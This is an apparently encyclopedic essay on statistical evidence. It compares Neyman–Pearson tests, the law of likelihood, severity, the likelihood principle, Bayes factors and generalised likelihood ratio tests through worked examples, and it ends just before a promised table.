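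The Neyman–Pearson lemma better supports using the likelihood ratio to tell which hypothesis the evidence favors than to measure how strongly. It does not show that a ratio of 8 has the same force in every experiment. Reading the ratio as a Bayes factor gives the number a constant meaning, but that meaning is Bayesian, even for someone who reports it without prior odds. Royall suggested 8 and 32 as benchmarks for fairly strong and strong evidence. Someone comparing a two-headed coin with a fair one would reach these values after three and five heads in a row.

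As Bickel notes, Edwards and Royall limited this use of the ratio to simple hypotheses. In Royall's example, a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients, and the old treatment's success rate was about 0.2. A standard test rejects "the rate is at most 0.2" at any size above 0.003. Royall denied that the data are strong evidence for "the rate is above 0.2", because that hypothesis includes a rate of 0.9, under which the data are 22 times less probable than under 0.2. He would report only comparisons between specific rates, such as that the data favor 0.8 over 0.2 by a factor of 4, or 0.5 over 0.8 by a factor of 22.

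The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, objects that a tester who rejects "at most 0.2" claims only that the rate is higher than 0.2, not that every higher rate fits the data better. This is a fair account of what people mean by such a rejection. It also exposes a gap in the law of likelihood, because Royall wanted neither to average over the possible rates nor to choose the best-fitting one.

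### Before and after the trial

Hacking argued that Neyman–Pearson tests suit betting before a trial but not evaluation after it. The following experiment shows what he had in mind.

| Outcome | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A test that rejects H0 when C occurs has size 0.05 and power 0.80. Another test, which rejects H0 when A or B occurs, has the same size but a power of only 0.10, so before the trial everyone would choose the first. But if A occurs, H0 is certainly false, and only the second test rejects it.

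Mayo (1982), in *On After-Trial Criticisms of Neyman-Pearson Theory of Statistics*, points out that the tests in Hacking's examples are not the best available. Here the best test of size 0.05 rejects H0 when A or C occurs and has a power of 0.85. A test constructed by the lemma always rejects H0 on outcomes that are impossible under H0, so this version of the objection fails.

The conflict arises again when the best test of a fixed size has a very low cut-off, as it does with thirty normal measurements. Mayo accepts that such conflicts exist but denies that they refute the theory. To show that a test is inadequate, a critic must assume that tests ought to agree with the likelihoods after the trial. Neyman and Pearson never accepted this, so the critic assumes what is in dispute.

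The philosopher Stephen Spielman tried to avoid this difficulty by requiring only that a particular verdict probably be correct. Mayo replied that this requirement is also foreign to the theory. If probability means long-run frequency and the parameter is a constant, a particular verdict is either right or wrong, with no probability in between. Spielman answered that a theory concerned only with long runs was "too narrow to bother refuting".

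Mayo's argument defends the theory from a charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that error rates are relevant to a particular result. One can accept her argument and still follow the British statistician George Barnard, who recommended in 1950 that probabilities guide the planning of an experiment and likelihoods its interpretation. He quotes this recommendation in *The Logic of Statistical Inference* (1972), a review of Hacking's book. An investigator who follows it uses the lemma to decide how many measurements to take, then interprets them by the observed ratio instead of the test's verdict.

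### Error rates as evidence

Others wanted error rates to have a role after the data are observed as well as before. Birnbaum proposed what he called the confidence concept of evidence. He thought a concept of evidence was plausible only if, under it, strong evidence for H1 over H0 occurs with small probability when H0 is true and with much larger probability when H1 is true. He illustrated this with his own interpretations of several reports. The last column of the table, added here, gives the verdict's probability under the hypothesis it favours divided by its probability under the other.

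| Verdict | α | β | Birnbaum's reading | Ratio for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject H0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | worthless | 1 |
| do not reject H0 | 0 | 0.2 | weak evidence for H0 | 5 |
| reject H0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | strong evidence for H1 | 15 |
| reject H0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | very strong evidence for H1 | 80 |
| reject H0 | 0 | 0.2 | conclusive evidence for H1 | infinite |

His readings increase with the ratio. In these cases the confidence concept amounts to applying the law of likelihood to the verdict and ignoring the details of the data that led to it.

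Those details can matter a great deal. If four normal measurements have a mean of exactly 1, the likelihood ratio is 7.4. A test that only just rejects H0 on these data has size 0.023 and power 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 22 if we know only that the test rejected. Goodman compares this inflation to a school describing the student who ranks fifteenth in a class of a hundred as "within the top 15 percent", which sounds as if the student might be first.

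Birnbaum's concept allows more than two verdicts. He described a test that combines two ordinary tests to separate strong evidence for H1, weak evidence, and strong evidence for H0. With more and more verdicts, each would cover a narrower range of likelihood ratios, until the report gave almost the ratio itself. Birnbaum admitted that the likelihood approach was more elegant and that his own concept had no precise theory. He had once favoured the likelihood approach, but by 1969 he had concluded that it offered no way to assess or control the probability of a mistaken interpretation.

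Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Suppose sixteen normally distributed measurements have a mean of 0.75, and the claim is that the true mean is above some value m. The severity with which the claim passes is the probability of a sample mean no higher than 0.75 if the true mean were only m.

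| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| mean above 0 | 0.999 |
| mean above 0.25 | 0.977 |
| mean above 0.5 | 0.841 |
| mean above 1 | 0.159 |

The likelihood ratio for a mean of 1 against a mean of 0 is 54.6, but the data are poor evidence that the mean is above 1. Severity applies directly to composite claims like this one, whereas the law of likelihood applies only to pairs of exact values.

In this example severity adds no information that the likelihoods lack. The four figures equal the posterior probabilities of the claims under a flat prior on the mean. The pharmacologist Michael Lew, commenting on Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, observed that severity curves and likelihood functions correspond one to one unless there are stopping rules or multiple tests to correct for. The accounts differ when the investigator has looked at the data before choosing what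 to test.

### A hypothesis made to fit the data

The standard example against the law of likelihood comes from Royall, who defended the law. You shuffle an ordinary-looking deck of cards, turn over the top one and find the ace of diamonds. This result has probability 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so by the law it supports the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52. Any other card would equally support a deck made up only of that card, so some trick deck is always better supported than a normal one. Barnard had made the general objection to Hacking's rule of rejecting a hypothesis when a rival is much better supported. He wrote that there is always such a rival, namely that things had to turn out as they did.

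Royall accepted the factor of 52. He thought people who found it disturbing were confusing evidence with belief. The ace is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, but a person can remain unconvinced because they already had good reason to think trick decks are rare. The card is also not evidence against the normal deck taken alone, because the law of likelihood only compares hypotheses.

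In a Bayesian analysis, drawing the ace of diamonds is evidence about which kind of trick deck this would be, but not about whether it is a trick deck. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the deck is a trick deck, with each of the 52 kinds equally likely. The prior probability that the deck is all aces of diamonds is then 1 in 52,000. After the draw it is 1 in 1,000, which is 52 times as high. But the draw also rules out the 51 other kinds, so the probability that the deck is a trick deck of some kind is still 1 in 1,000. The Bayes factor for "some trick deck" against "a normal deck" is 1, because both give the ace of diamonds probability 1/52.

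Mayo objects to the procedure. Even if the deck is normal, finding a trick deck that fits the drawn card will produce a factor of 52 with probability 1. The claim "this is a trick deck" therefore passes with severity 0, because no draw could have counted against it. By contrast, if someone named the ace of diamonds before the draw, a normal deck would produce that card with probability only 1/52.

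She also rejects the appeal to prior belief. In Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), she argues that even if a hypothesis constructed to fit the data is plausible, we would still want to give it less credit than the same hypothesis named in advance. A prior on the hypothesis can't reflect this difference. Relying on the prior also leaves the investigator, who is the person most likely to favour a pet theory, to correct for bias.

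For the deck, the Bayesian answer seems sufficient. The 52 rivals are easy to list, and the prior for each already accounts for choosing it from so many. In research, nobody can list every hypothesis an investigator might have thought up, and a prior chosen after seeing the data is hard to check, so Mayo's worry is strongest there. But severity depends on what the investigator would have claimed after drawing a different card, which can be as hard to establish as a prior.

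Lew defended the law more narrowly, arguing that one may compare likelihoods only within a single statistical model. On this view, the hypothesis that everything had to happen as it did belongs to a different model from the hypothesis that the deck is normal. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked what prevents one from expanding the model to include both hypotheses. Lew answered that an expanded model would need defined probabilities for all its parameter values. This requirement excludes some vague hypotheses but not a list of 52 decks.

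Hacking himself gave up the law of likelihood, partly because it can favor an absurdly exact hypothesis. Suppose an army captures an enemy tank whose engine has the serial number 2176, and knows that the numbers start at 1. By that law, the best-supported hypothesis about how many tanks the enemy made is that it made exactly 2,176. One can reply that this is only the best-supported single number, and that thousands of slightly larger numbers are almost as well supported.

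Hacking's deeper worry was whether equal likelihood ratios mean equal support in different problems. A total of 2,176 is better supported than a total of 3,000 by a factor of 3,000/2,176 = 1.38, and a single measurement of 0.82 in the normal example supports a mean of 1 over a mean of 0 by the same factor. Hacking was not inclined to say that the support was the same in both cases, and their error rates do differ. If the total is really 3,000, a factor of at least 1.38 in favour of 2,176 occurs 73 per cent of the time, whereas if the mean is really 0, a factor that large in favour of 1 occurs 21 per cent of the time.

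A Bayesian would still be right to multiply the odds by 1.38 in both cases. The error rates differ because they also depend on results that could have occurred but did not. With tanks, any serial number above 2176 would have refuted the smaller total, whereas a single normal measurement can never be conclusive. These other possible results matter for choosing which experiment to do, but the two sides disagree about whether they change the meaning of the result obtained.

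### Three hypotheses

A high ratio can also go to a hypothesis that the data have made much less probable. In the normal example, a single measurement of 5 favours a mean of 1 over a mean of 0 by about 90 to 1. Now add a third possibility, that the mean is 5, and give the three hypotheses these prior probabilities:

| Mean | Prior probability | Density at 5, relative to the highest | Posterior probability |
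|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.0000037 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.00034 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.998 |

The odds of a mean of 1 against a mean of 0 have risen from even to 90 to 1, but the probability of each has fallen sharply, so it would be misleading to call the measurement strong evidence for a mean of 1.

A likelihoodist would agree, because under the law data support a hypothesis only relative to another. The full report is that the data favour a mean of 1 over 0 by a factor of 90, and a mean of 5 over 1 by a factor of about 3,000. Royall considered measuring support by the change in a hypothesis's own probability, but objected that the change depends on the prior. In the example, the same measurement would have raised the probability of a mean of 1 if the prior probability of a mean of 5 had been below about one in 6,000, with the rest divided equally between 0 and 1. By this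 measure, two people with different priors could disagree about whether the result was evidence for a mean of 1, even though they agreed on the factor of 90.

Many Bayesians accept the need to specify every serious rival hypothesis and its prior, because they want to know how probable each hypothesis has become. In *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, the statistician Michael Evans (2024) wants to know whether the data are evidence for or against a hypothesised value, and how strong that evidence is. A comparison of two values cannot supply all of this.

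An error statistician would test each claim separately. The claim that the mean is at most 1 has a severity of only 0.00003, since a mean of 1 would almost never produce a measurement above 5. The claim that the mean is above 0 passes with a severity of almost 1. These assessments require no third hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues likewise consider it a shortcoming that the likelihood ratio cannot provide evidence against one hypothesis without an explicit rival.

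Barnard, who was sympathetic to likelihood, accepted the same limitation. He thought that when a hypothesis fits badly, the investigator must decide whether to look for a better one, and that a theory that only compares hypotheses cannot help with that decision. The law handles the third hypothesis correctly once someone has proposed it, but a factor of 90 gives the investigator no reason to look for it.

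### The likelihood principle

The law of likelihood is a way to interpret a likelihood ratio, while the likelihood principle is a claim about which features of an experiment matter to its evidence. Under the principle, if two experiments concern the same unknown parameter and their outcomes have proportional likelihood functions, the outcomes are equivalent as evidence about that parameter. The principle also implies that outcomes that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant once the data are in.

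Suppose one investigator tosses a coin 12 times and gets 3 heads. Another tosses a coin until the third head, which comes on the twelfth toss. If heads have probability p, these outcomes have probabilities

220 p³(1 − p)⁹ and 55 p³(1 − p)⁹.

Suppose one experiment tosses a coin 12 times and gets 3 heads, while another tosses it until the third head, which comes on the 12th toss. If p is the probability of heads, the first result has probability 220p³(1 − p)⁹ and the second has probability 55p³(1 − p)⁹. The first is four times the second whatever p is, so by the likelihood principle the two results give the same evidence about p. If H0 is that the coin is fair and H1 is that it lands heads a quarter of the time, the likelihood ratio of H1 to H0 is 4.8 in both experiments.

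The best non-randomised tests of size at most 0.05 reach different verdicts on the two results. In the first experiment, a fair coin gives 3 or fewer heads with probability 0.073, so the test does not reject H0. In the second, a fair coin needs 12 or more tosses with probability 0.033, so the test rejects it. The lemma's ranking of outcomes is consistent with the principle, since it depends only on the ratio. The conflict comes from using a fixed size to choose the cut-off. A test that minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities, with fixed weights, gives the same verdict in both experiments.

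Birnbaum showed in 1962 that the likelihood principle follows from two other principles that many statisticians accepted.

- Sufficiency: if two outcomes of one experiment differ only in a way whose probability is the same under every hypothesis, they provide the same evidence.
- Conditionality: if a chance device unrelated to the hypotheses selects which experiment to run, the evidence is that of the experiment actually run.

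To apply sufficiency and conditionality to the coin, suppose a fair die chooses between the two experiments with equal probability. In this combined experiment, the outcome "twelve tosses planned, 3 heads" has probability 110 p³(1 − p)⁹, and the outcome "third head on the twelfth toss" has probability 27.5 p³(1 − p)⁹. Given that one of the two has occurred, it is the first with probability 4/5, whatever the value of p. Knowing which one occurred therefore provides no information about p, so by sufficiency the two outcomes are equivalent as evidence. By conditionality, each is also equivalent to the same result in an experiment that no die selected. So 3 heads in 12 planned tosses and a third head on the twelfth toss provide the same evidence. The same construction works for any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods.

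The result was awkward for anyone who accepted both premises and also used error rates. Pratt illustrated the principle with a story in his comment on Birnbaum's paper. An engineer measures the voltages of a sample of electron tubes. The readings run from 75 to 99 volts, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 4, and a statistician computes an ordinary confidence interval for the mean. The statistician then notices that the voltmeter reads only up to 100 volts. Higher voltages would have gone unrecorded, so the interval needs a new calculation. The engineer replies that a second meter, with a higher range, was ready for any such tube, so the statistician keeps the original interval. The next day the engineer discovers that the second meter had been broken. The statistician learns that the engineer would not have waited for a repair and insists on the new calculation.

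The engineer is baffled, because no tube came close to needing the second meter and its condition had no effect on any reading. The likelihoods support the engineer's view, since each reading contributes the same density whether or not the second meter worked. A defender of error rates can say that a 95 per cent guarantee covers all the samples that might have arisen, including some with tubes above 100 volts, and that the broken meter would have changed the readings in those samples. This describes the guarantee correctly, but it is a much less plausible account of what the engineer learned about these tubes.

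Mayo challenged the derivation itself in a 2014 paper in *Statistical Science*. In the coin example, a statistician who follows conditionality reports 0.073 for the first result and 0.033 for the second, each calculated from the experiment actually run. A statistician who applies sufficiency to the combined experiment and merges the two outcomes reports the average, 0.053, which conditionality forbids. Mayo concluded that, for someone who measures evidence by error rates, the two steps of the proof require incompatible calculations, so the likelihood principle does not follow.

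Her objection lets a statistician accept conditionality and still reject the likelihood principle, provided that sufficiency applies only within the experiment actually run. But this restriction needs its own defence, and it means that identical sequences of heads and tails can differ as evidence because of different stopping plans, even when the plans did not affect the sequences. Defenders of error rates accept this because an investigator who is free to stop whenever the data look favourable can mislead.

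Gandenberger has since offered a new proof of the likelihood principle from different premises. He accepts the principle, but in a comment on Mayo's post he concedes that, because of cases like the trick deck, likelihoods alone cannot determine what someone should believe.

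## Hypotheses with unknown parameters: averaging or maximising the likelihood

Royall would compare only exact values of a parameter, but scientists usually test claims such as "the treatment has some effect", which don't specify the size of the effect. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies only when H1 gives a single probability for each outcome, so one must first average the likelihood over the parameter or maximise it. A version of the lemma still holds after averaging but not after maximising, although maximising is more common.

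### Why one test is seldom best

In the normal example with four measurements, H1 might instead allow the mean to be either 1 or −1. The best test of size 0.05 against a mean of 1 still rejects H0 when x̄ is above 0.822, with a power of 0.639. The best test against a mean of −1 rejects H0 when x̄ is below −0.822. Each test has almost no power against the other alternative. If the mean is −1, the first test rejects H0 about once in 7,500 experiments.

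Neyman and Pearson saw that the best region may depend on the alternative, but thought this would cause no difficulty in practice. They wrote that if x̄ is above 0, one deals first with the means above 0, and anyone who does not reject H0 in favour of those will certainly not reject it in favour of the means below 0. An investigator who follows this advice, testing at 5 per cent on whichever side of 0 x̄ falls, rejects H0 whenever x̄ is more than 0.822 from 0, so the test has a size of 0.10. A two-sided test of size 0.05 rejects only when x̄ is more than 0.980 from 0, and its power against either mean is 0.516.

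So the two-sided test's power is well below 0.639, the most that any test can achieve against each mean taken alone. Econometricians plot this maximum for every value of the parameter and call the curve the power envelope. Ketz, McCloskey and Scherer (2025), in *Numerical Analysis of Test Optimality*, warn that comparing a test with this envelope can be unfair, because each point on it may belong to a different test. In the example, a test with power 0.639 against both means would have a total power of 1.278, but no test of size 0.05 can exceed 1.032, the two-sided test's total.

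### The Karlin–Rubin theorem

The difficulty disappears in many one-sided problems, as it did in the normal example when every alternative mean was above 0. Statisticians call a test that is best against every alternative uniformly most powerful. The Karlin–Rubin theorem, named after Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin, gives a general condition under which such a test exists.

Suppose the likelihood ratio of any larger value of θ to any smaller one depends on the data only through a single number T, and never decreases as T increases. Then rejecting H0 when T exceeds a cut-off is a uniformly most powerful test of H0: θ ≤ θ₀ against θ > θ₀. The proof uses the lemma twice.

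1. Pick any θ₁ above θ₀. Rejecting for large T is a likelihood-ratio test of θ₀ against θ₁, so by the lemma it is the best test of its size. The cut-off depends only on θ₀ and the size, so the same test is best against every θ₁ above θ₀.
2. For any θ′ < θ″, the rule is also a best test of θ′ against θ″. A best test has at least as much power as one that ignores the data and rejects at random equally often. The probability of rejection therefore never falls as θ rises, and a size of 0.05 at θ₀ guarantees a rate of at most 0.05 everywhere below it.

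Any rival test with a false-rejection rate of at most 0.05 for every θ up to θ₀ also meets that limit at θ₀, so it cannot have more power at any θ₁.

The condition holds for tests of a binomial proportion, a Poisson mean or a normal variance, among others. Neyman and Pearson remarked that when one region is best against all the alternatives, as in these problems, even knowing the alternatives' exact prior probabilities would not lead to a better one.

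A one-sided hypothesis is not enough by itself. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has much heavier tails. For a single measurement x, the likelihood ratio of a Cauchy distribution centred at 1 to one centred at 0 is

(1 + x²)/(1 + (x − 1)²).

This ratio is highest, about 2.6, when x is 1.6, and falls towards 1 as x grows, because a very large value is almost equally surprising under both hypotheses. The best test of size 0.05 rejects H0 only if x lies between about 1.37 and 1.94, so it does not reject when x is 10. Against a centre of 5, the best test of the same size never rejects in that range, where the data favour 0 over 5.

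### The lemma for Bayes factors

When no test is best against every alternative, an investigator can still ask for the greatest power on average. Let w₁(θ) be the prior density on the parameter under H1, so that the marginal likelihood of an outcome x is

m₁(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) w₁(θ) dθ.

For any rejection region R, add up m₁(x) over the outcomes in R. Every term is non-negative, so we may change the order and sum over x before integrating over θ:

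Σ m₁(x) = ∫ w₁(θ) [Σ p(x | θ)] dθ, with both sums taken over the outcomes in R.

The term in square brackets is the power of the test at θ, so the whole expression is the power averaged over θ with weights w₁. If H0 is composite, the same steps with a prior w₀ and a marginal likelihood m₀ give the average size.

The lemma applies to m₁ and m₀ as it does to any two simple hypotheses. The region where m₁(x) > c·m₀(x), which is where the Bayes factor exceeds c, has the greatest average power of all regions with the same or smaller average size. The Bayes factor is therefore the best statistic for comparing two composite hypotheses when power and size are averaged over the two priors, just as the likelihood ratio is the best for two simple hypotheses.

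Zhang (2017) extended the lemma to general hypotheses in this way and used it to set thresholds for Bayes factors that control the type I error, which conventional Bayesian tests do not. Fowlie published the result, without tying it to any particular model, as a reason for non-Bayesians to compute Bayes factors. The proof is short enough that papers on other subjects include it as a tool. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) gives it for a finite list of alternatives, and *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) for general weights.

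Fowlie stresses that a simple H0 has no unknown parameters to average over, so the size is the ordinary false-rejection rate. A wrong or unusual prior on the alternative reduces power but cannot increase that rate. If H0 is composite, the guarantee is weaker, because the false-rejection rate can average 0.05 and still be higher at some parameter values.

In this use the prior is a weight function that determines which alternatives the test will be strong against, and it need not express anyone's beliefs. Carzon, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *On Focusing Statistical Power for Searches and Measurements in Particle Physics*, credit Good with first proposing the Bayes factor as an ordinary test statistic, a practice Good called a compromise between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. Neyman and Pearson had already described the criterion itself in 1933. They noted that the prior probabilities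 of the alternatives sometimes have exact values, as in certain Mendelian problems. One could then, in theory, choose the region of a given size that minimises the chance of accepting H0 when one of the weighted alternatives is true, which is the region with the greatest average power. They doubted that such calculations had much value in general, and thought that vague prior confidence in some alternatives belonged in the final judgement and not in the test.

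The result fits the Karlin–Rubin theorem. If H0 is a single value and the likelihood ratio of every alternative to it increases with T, so does any weighted average of those ratios. Every prior on the alternatives therefore leads to the same test, a connection that Fowlie also draws. In Haldane's primrose problem, a different prior on the proportion of cross-overs would change the factor of 386, but the best test would still reject H0 when cross-overs are few.

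### Two means with unequal weights

The choice of weights matters when the alternatives lie on both sides of H0. Return to four measurements and means of 1 and −1, and give the mean of 1 a weight of 0.9 and the mean of −1 a weight of 0.1. The Bayes factor is

B = 0.9·exp(4x̄ − 2) + 0.1·exp(−4x̄ − 2).

B is large when x̄ is far from 0 in either direction, but x̄ has to be further from 0 on the negative side to give the same value. The test of size 0.05 rejects H0 when B is above 3.46, which happens when x̄ is above 0.836 or below −1.386.

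| Test of size 0.05 | Rejects when | Power, mean 1 | Power, mean −1 | Average, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | x̄ > 0.836 or x̄ < −1.386 | 0.628 | 0.220 | 0.588 | 0.424 |
| One-sided | x̄ > 0.822 | 0.639 | 0.0001 | 0.575 | 0.319 |
| Two-sided | x̄ > 0.980 or x̄ < −0.980 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The Bayes factor test has 0.010 less power than the one-sided test against a mean of 1 and 0.220 more against a mean of −1, so its average power is higher even though the mean of −1 has only a tenth of the weight. A sample with a mean of 0.83, just inside the one-sided test's rejection region, has a B of 3.4, while a sample with a mean of −1.5 has a B of 5.5. Including samples like the second in the rejection region therefore adds more average power per unit of size.

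With equal weights the Bayes factor depends only on the distance of x̄ from 0, so the best test is the two-sided one. Ketz and colleagues use a similar pair of means, with a single measurement, to introduce an algorithm that takes a test devised for other reasons and adjusts the weights until the best test for those weights is as close to it as possible. Given the two-sided test, the algorithm moves the weight on the mean of 1 from 0.1 to 0.5, where the best test is the two-sided test itself. The two-sided test is therefore optimal for some weights, although its power is below the envelope.

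They applied the method to two econometric tests whose optimality was uncertain. Economists use the first, the conditional likelihood ratio test, when the variables that help them isolate a causal effect are only weakly related to the supposed cause. They found weights for which this test's power was virtually indistinguishable from the best. The second, a more recent procedure for parameters that may lie at the edge of their possible range, had power at most about 0.3 percentage points below the best.

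*Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (2025) considers criteria that average some function of the power. The lemma applies directly only when that function is the power itself. Suppose an investigator wants to avoid very low power against any alternative and so averages the square root of the power, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The best test is still a Bayes factor test, but its weights are about 0.86 and 0.14. The mean of −1 gets more weight because the test has so little power against it. Since the weights in the Bayes factor now depend on the power attained, they cannot be interpreted as a prior.

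Weights also leave the test with little power against some alternatives. If the true mean is −0.2, the Bayes factor test in the table rejects H0 with probability 0.028, less often than when H0 is true. Statisticians call such a test biased, and textbooks often exclude biased tests before looking for the best one. Carzon and colleagues think this is a mistake when the lost power is against alternatives of no practical interest. Excluding biased tests is also a way of choosing which alternatives the test has power against, though a less explicit one than weighting.

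Their own application was measuring how strongly the Higgs boson couples to another particle, the tau lepton. They expressed this as a signal strength, which is 1 if the Standard Model of particle physics is correct. They tested each possible strength as a hypothesis and reported the interval of values that the tests did not reject. More powerful tests give shorter intervals. They compared the usual test, based on the maximum likelihood, with a Bayes factor whose normal weight function was centred on 1. On simulated data with a true strength of 1, the Bayes factor shortened the median 68 per cent interval by 13 per cent with a wide weight function and by 21 per cent with a narrow one. At the 95 per cent level, the reductions were only 6 and 11 per cent.

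The narrow function helped over a smaller range of true strengths, so they preferred the wide one. With either function, the intervals keep their stated coverage even when the function puts most of its weight on the wrong strengths, because the cut-off comes from the distribution of the statistic under each hypothesis tested. But they warn against choosing the weight function from the same data used in the test.

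### The ranking and the value

For an unknown normal mean with a normal prior centred on 0, the Bayes factor increases with the distance of z = √n x̄ from 0, whatever the prior's standard deviation τ. The best test of size 0.05 therefore rejects H0 when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, for every τ. The same is true of any prior that is symmetric about 0. Such a prior gives equal weight to μ and −μ, and the average of their likelihood ratios is

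exp(−nμ²/2) · ½[exp(√n μz) + exp(−√n μz)],

which increases as z moves away from 0 in either direction. An average of such terms over all values of μ must do so as well.

So investigators with very different priors should use the same test, but they will compute different Bayes factors. The table is for four measurements, and its last column is for a sample mean of 1.2, which gives z = 2.4.

| τ | Cut-off for B at size 0.05 | Average power | B if x̄ = 1.2 |
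|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.166 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.381 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.635 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.922 | 0.88 |

All four investigators reject H0 on a sample mean of 1.2. Under three of their priors this result favours H1, but under the fourth, with τ = 10, it slightly favours H0. This is consistent with the lemma, which guarantees each investigator the greatest average power for their own prior. That guarantee depends only on how B orders the samples.

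*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* notes that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the rejection region. If the weights in the two-mean example were 9 and 1 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the statistic would be ten times as large for every sample and the cut-off would rise from 3.46 to 34.6, so every decision would stay the same. But a Bayesian who multiplied the prior odds by that statistic would get posterior odds ten times too high.

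Fowlie suggests that the lemma could help to reconcile Bayesians with their opponents. It does give opponents a good reason to compute the Bayes factor, but they can accept that reason and use the factor only to rank the samples, without agreeing that a factor of 4.48 means more than a factor of 2.98.

### The generalised likelihood ratio

Neyman and Pearson preferred to avoid weights altogether. Their principle of likelihood leads to the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR),

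GLR = (highest likelihood under H1) / (highest likelihood under H0).

Neyman and Pearson compared H0 with the best-fitting of all the admissible hypotheses, H0 included, but for most purposes including H0 doesn't change the test. In the normal problem, if H1 allows any mean other than 0, the best-fitting mean is x̄ and the GLR is exp(z²/2). This increases as z moves away from 0, so the test is again two-sided.

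In 1933 Neyman and Pearson had two arguments for the method besides its intuitive appeal. When H0 is simple and one region is best against all the alternatives, the GLR leads to that region. When no region is best against all of them, the GLR gives what they called "a good compromise", though they did not claim it was the best one. Their example was a test of a specified mean and standard deviation together, against alternatives that can differ in both. Against an alternative with a larger standard deviation, the best test rejects H0 when the point formed by the sample's mean and standard deviation lies outside a certain circle. Against one with a smaller standard deviation, it rejects when the point lies inside a circle. The circles differ from one alternative to the next, but the regions in which the various tests accept H0 overlap in a central area, and the GLR accepts H0 there.

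The method has also spread because it is convenient. The American statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that when H0 is true, in large samples and under certain conditions, twice the logarithm of the GLR approximately follows a distribution that depends only on how many parameters H0 fixes. An investigator who tests one parameter at the 5 per cent level can reject H0 when this statistic exceeds 3.84, without choosing a prior or calculating a new cut-off.

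The statistician Erich Lehmann did not think these reasons sufficient. In *On likelihood ratio tests* (2006), he objected that large-sample results are a poor guide to small samples, that the intuition has no strong logical basis, and that the GLR agrees with other methods mostly in standard problems, where all the methods agree. The lemma itself involves no maximisation, because each hypothesis has only one likelihood.

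The following experiment has two alternatives, H1a and H1b, which are mirror images of each other.

| Outcome | Under H0 | Under H1a | Under H1b | Higher ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.025 | 0 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

At size 0.05, the GLR test rejects H0 on A and B, because 1.8 is the highest ratio in the table. Its power is 0.045 against either alternative, so it rejects H0 less often when H0 is false than when it is true. The test based on the average ratio rejects on C and has power 0.08 against both. The GLR ranks A highly because H1a fits it well, even though A is impossible under H1b. Lehmann likewise explained that an outcome with a small ratio for one alternative may still belong in the rejection region because of its ratio for another.

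Lehmann's example uses a single measurement, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under H0. Under one alternative the density rises from left to right, and under the other it is the mirror image. If the rising density is convex, so that it gets steeper towards the right, the two methods give the same test, which rejects near 0 and near 1. If it is concave, so that it flattens out, the average ratio is highest in the middle, so the averaging test rejects there. The GLR test still rejects at the ends, and it has the lowest power of any test that treats the two directions alike. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* describes a family of densities in which the value of a single parameter determines which case applies.

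In problems with this kind of symmetry, averaging does not require a judgement about weights. A test that treats mirror-image outcomes alike has the same power against both alternatives, so its power against each equals its average power with equal weights. The average ratio gives the greatest average power, and therefore, among such tests, the greatest power against each alternative. Lehmann extended the argument to any finite set of alternatives that symmetries of the problem carry into one another. A version with integrals covers tests between two shapes of distribution whose centre is unknown, such as the normal and the Cauchy. Among tests whose result does not change when all the measurements shift by the same amount, integrating the likelihood over the centre is at least as good as maximising it for every possible centre, and usually better.

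Without symmetry the comparison is less clear, because averaging requires a choice of weights and, as Lehmann conceded, often makes the calculations more complicated. The GLR remains a sensible default in many ordinary problems, but its value is a poor substitute for a Bayes factor. With a simple H0, the highest of the likelihood ratios is at least as large as any average of them, so the GLR is never smaller than B, whatever the prior. In Haldane's example the GLR is about 3,150, compared with a Bayes factor of 386. In the normal problem the GLR is exp(z²/2), which is never below 1, so if it were read as a Bayes factor, no sample could count in favour of H0.

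### Johnson's uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests

Johnson (2013), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests*, proposed a different way to choose the prior under H1. The investigator first sets a threshold γ that the Bayes factor B must exceed to reject H0, then chooses the prior that makes B most likely to exceed γ, whatever the true value of the parameter. Such a prior exists for one-sided tests in many standard problems, including tests of a normal mean.

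Suppose H1 puts all its weight on a single mean μ₁ above 0. Then B = exp(n(μ₁x̄ − μ₁²/2)), and it exceeds γ when

x̄ > (ln γ)/(nμ₁) + μ₁/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when μ₁ = √(2 ln γ/n), where it also equals √(2 ln γ/n). Spreading the prior over several positive means cannot lower this boundary, because if x̄ is at or below it, the likelihood ratio of every positive mean to 0 is at most γ, and so is any average of those ratios. Johnson's test therefore rejects H0 exactly when the one-sided GLR exceeds γ, although the statistic it reports is a Bayes factor.

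With sixteen measurements and γ = 10, the optimal μ₁ is 0.536. The table compares this value with an alternative mean of 1 when the true mean is 1.

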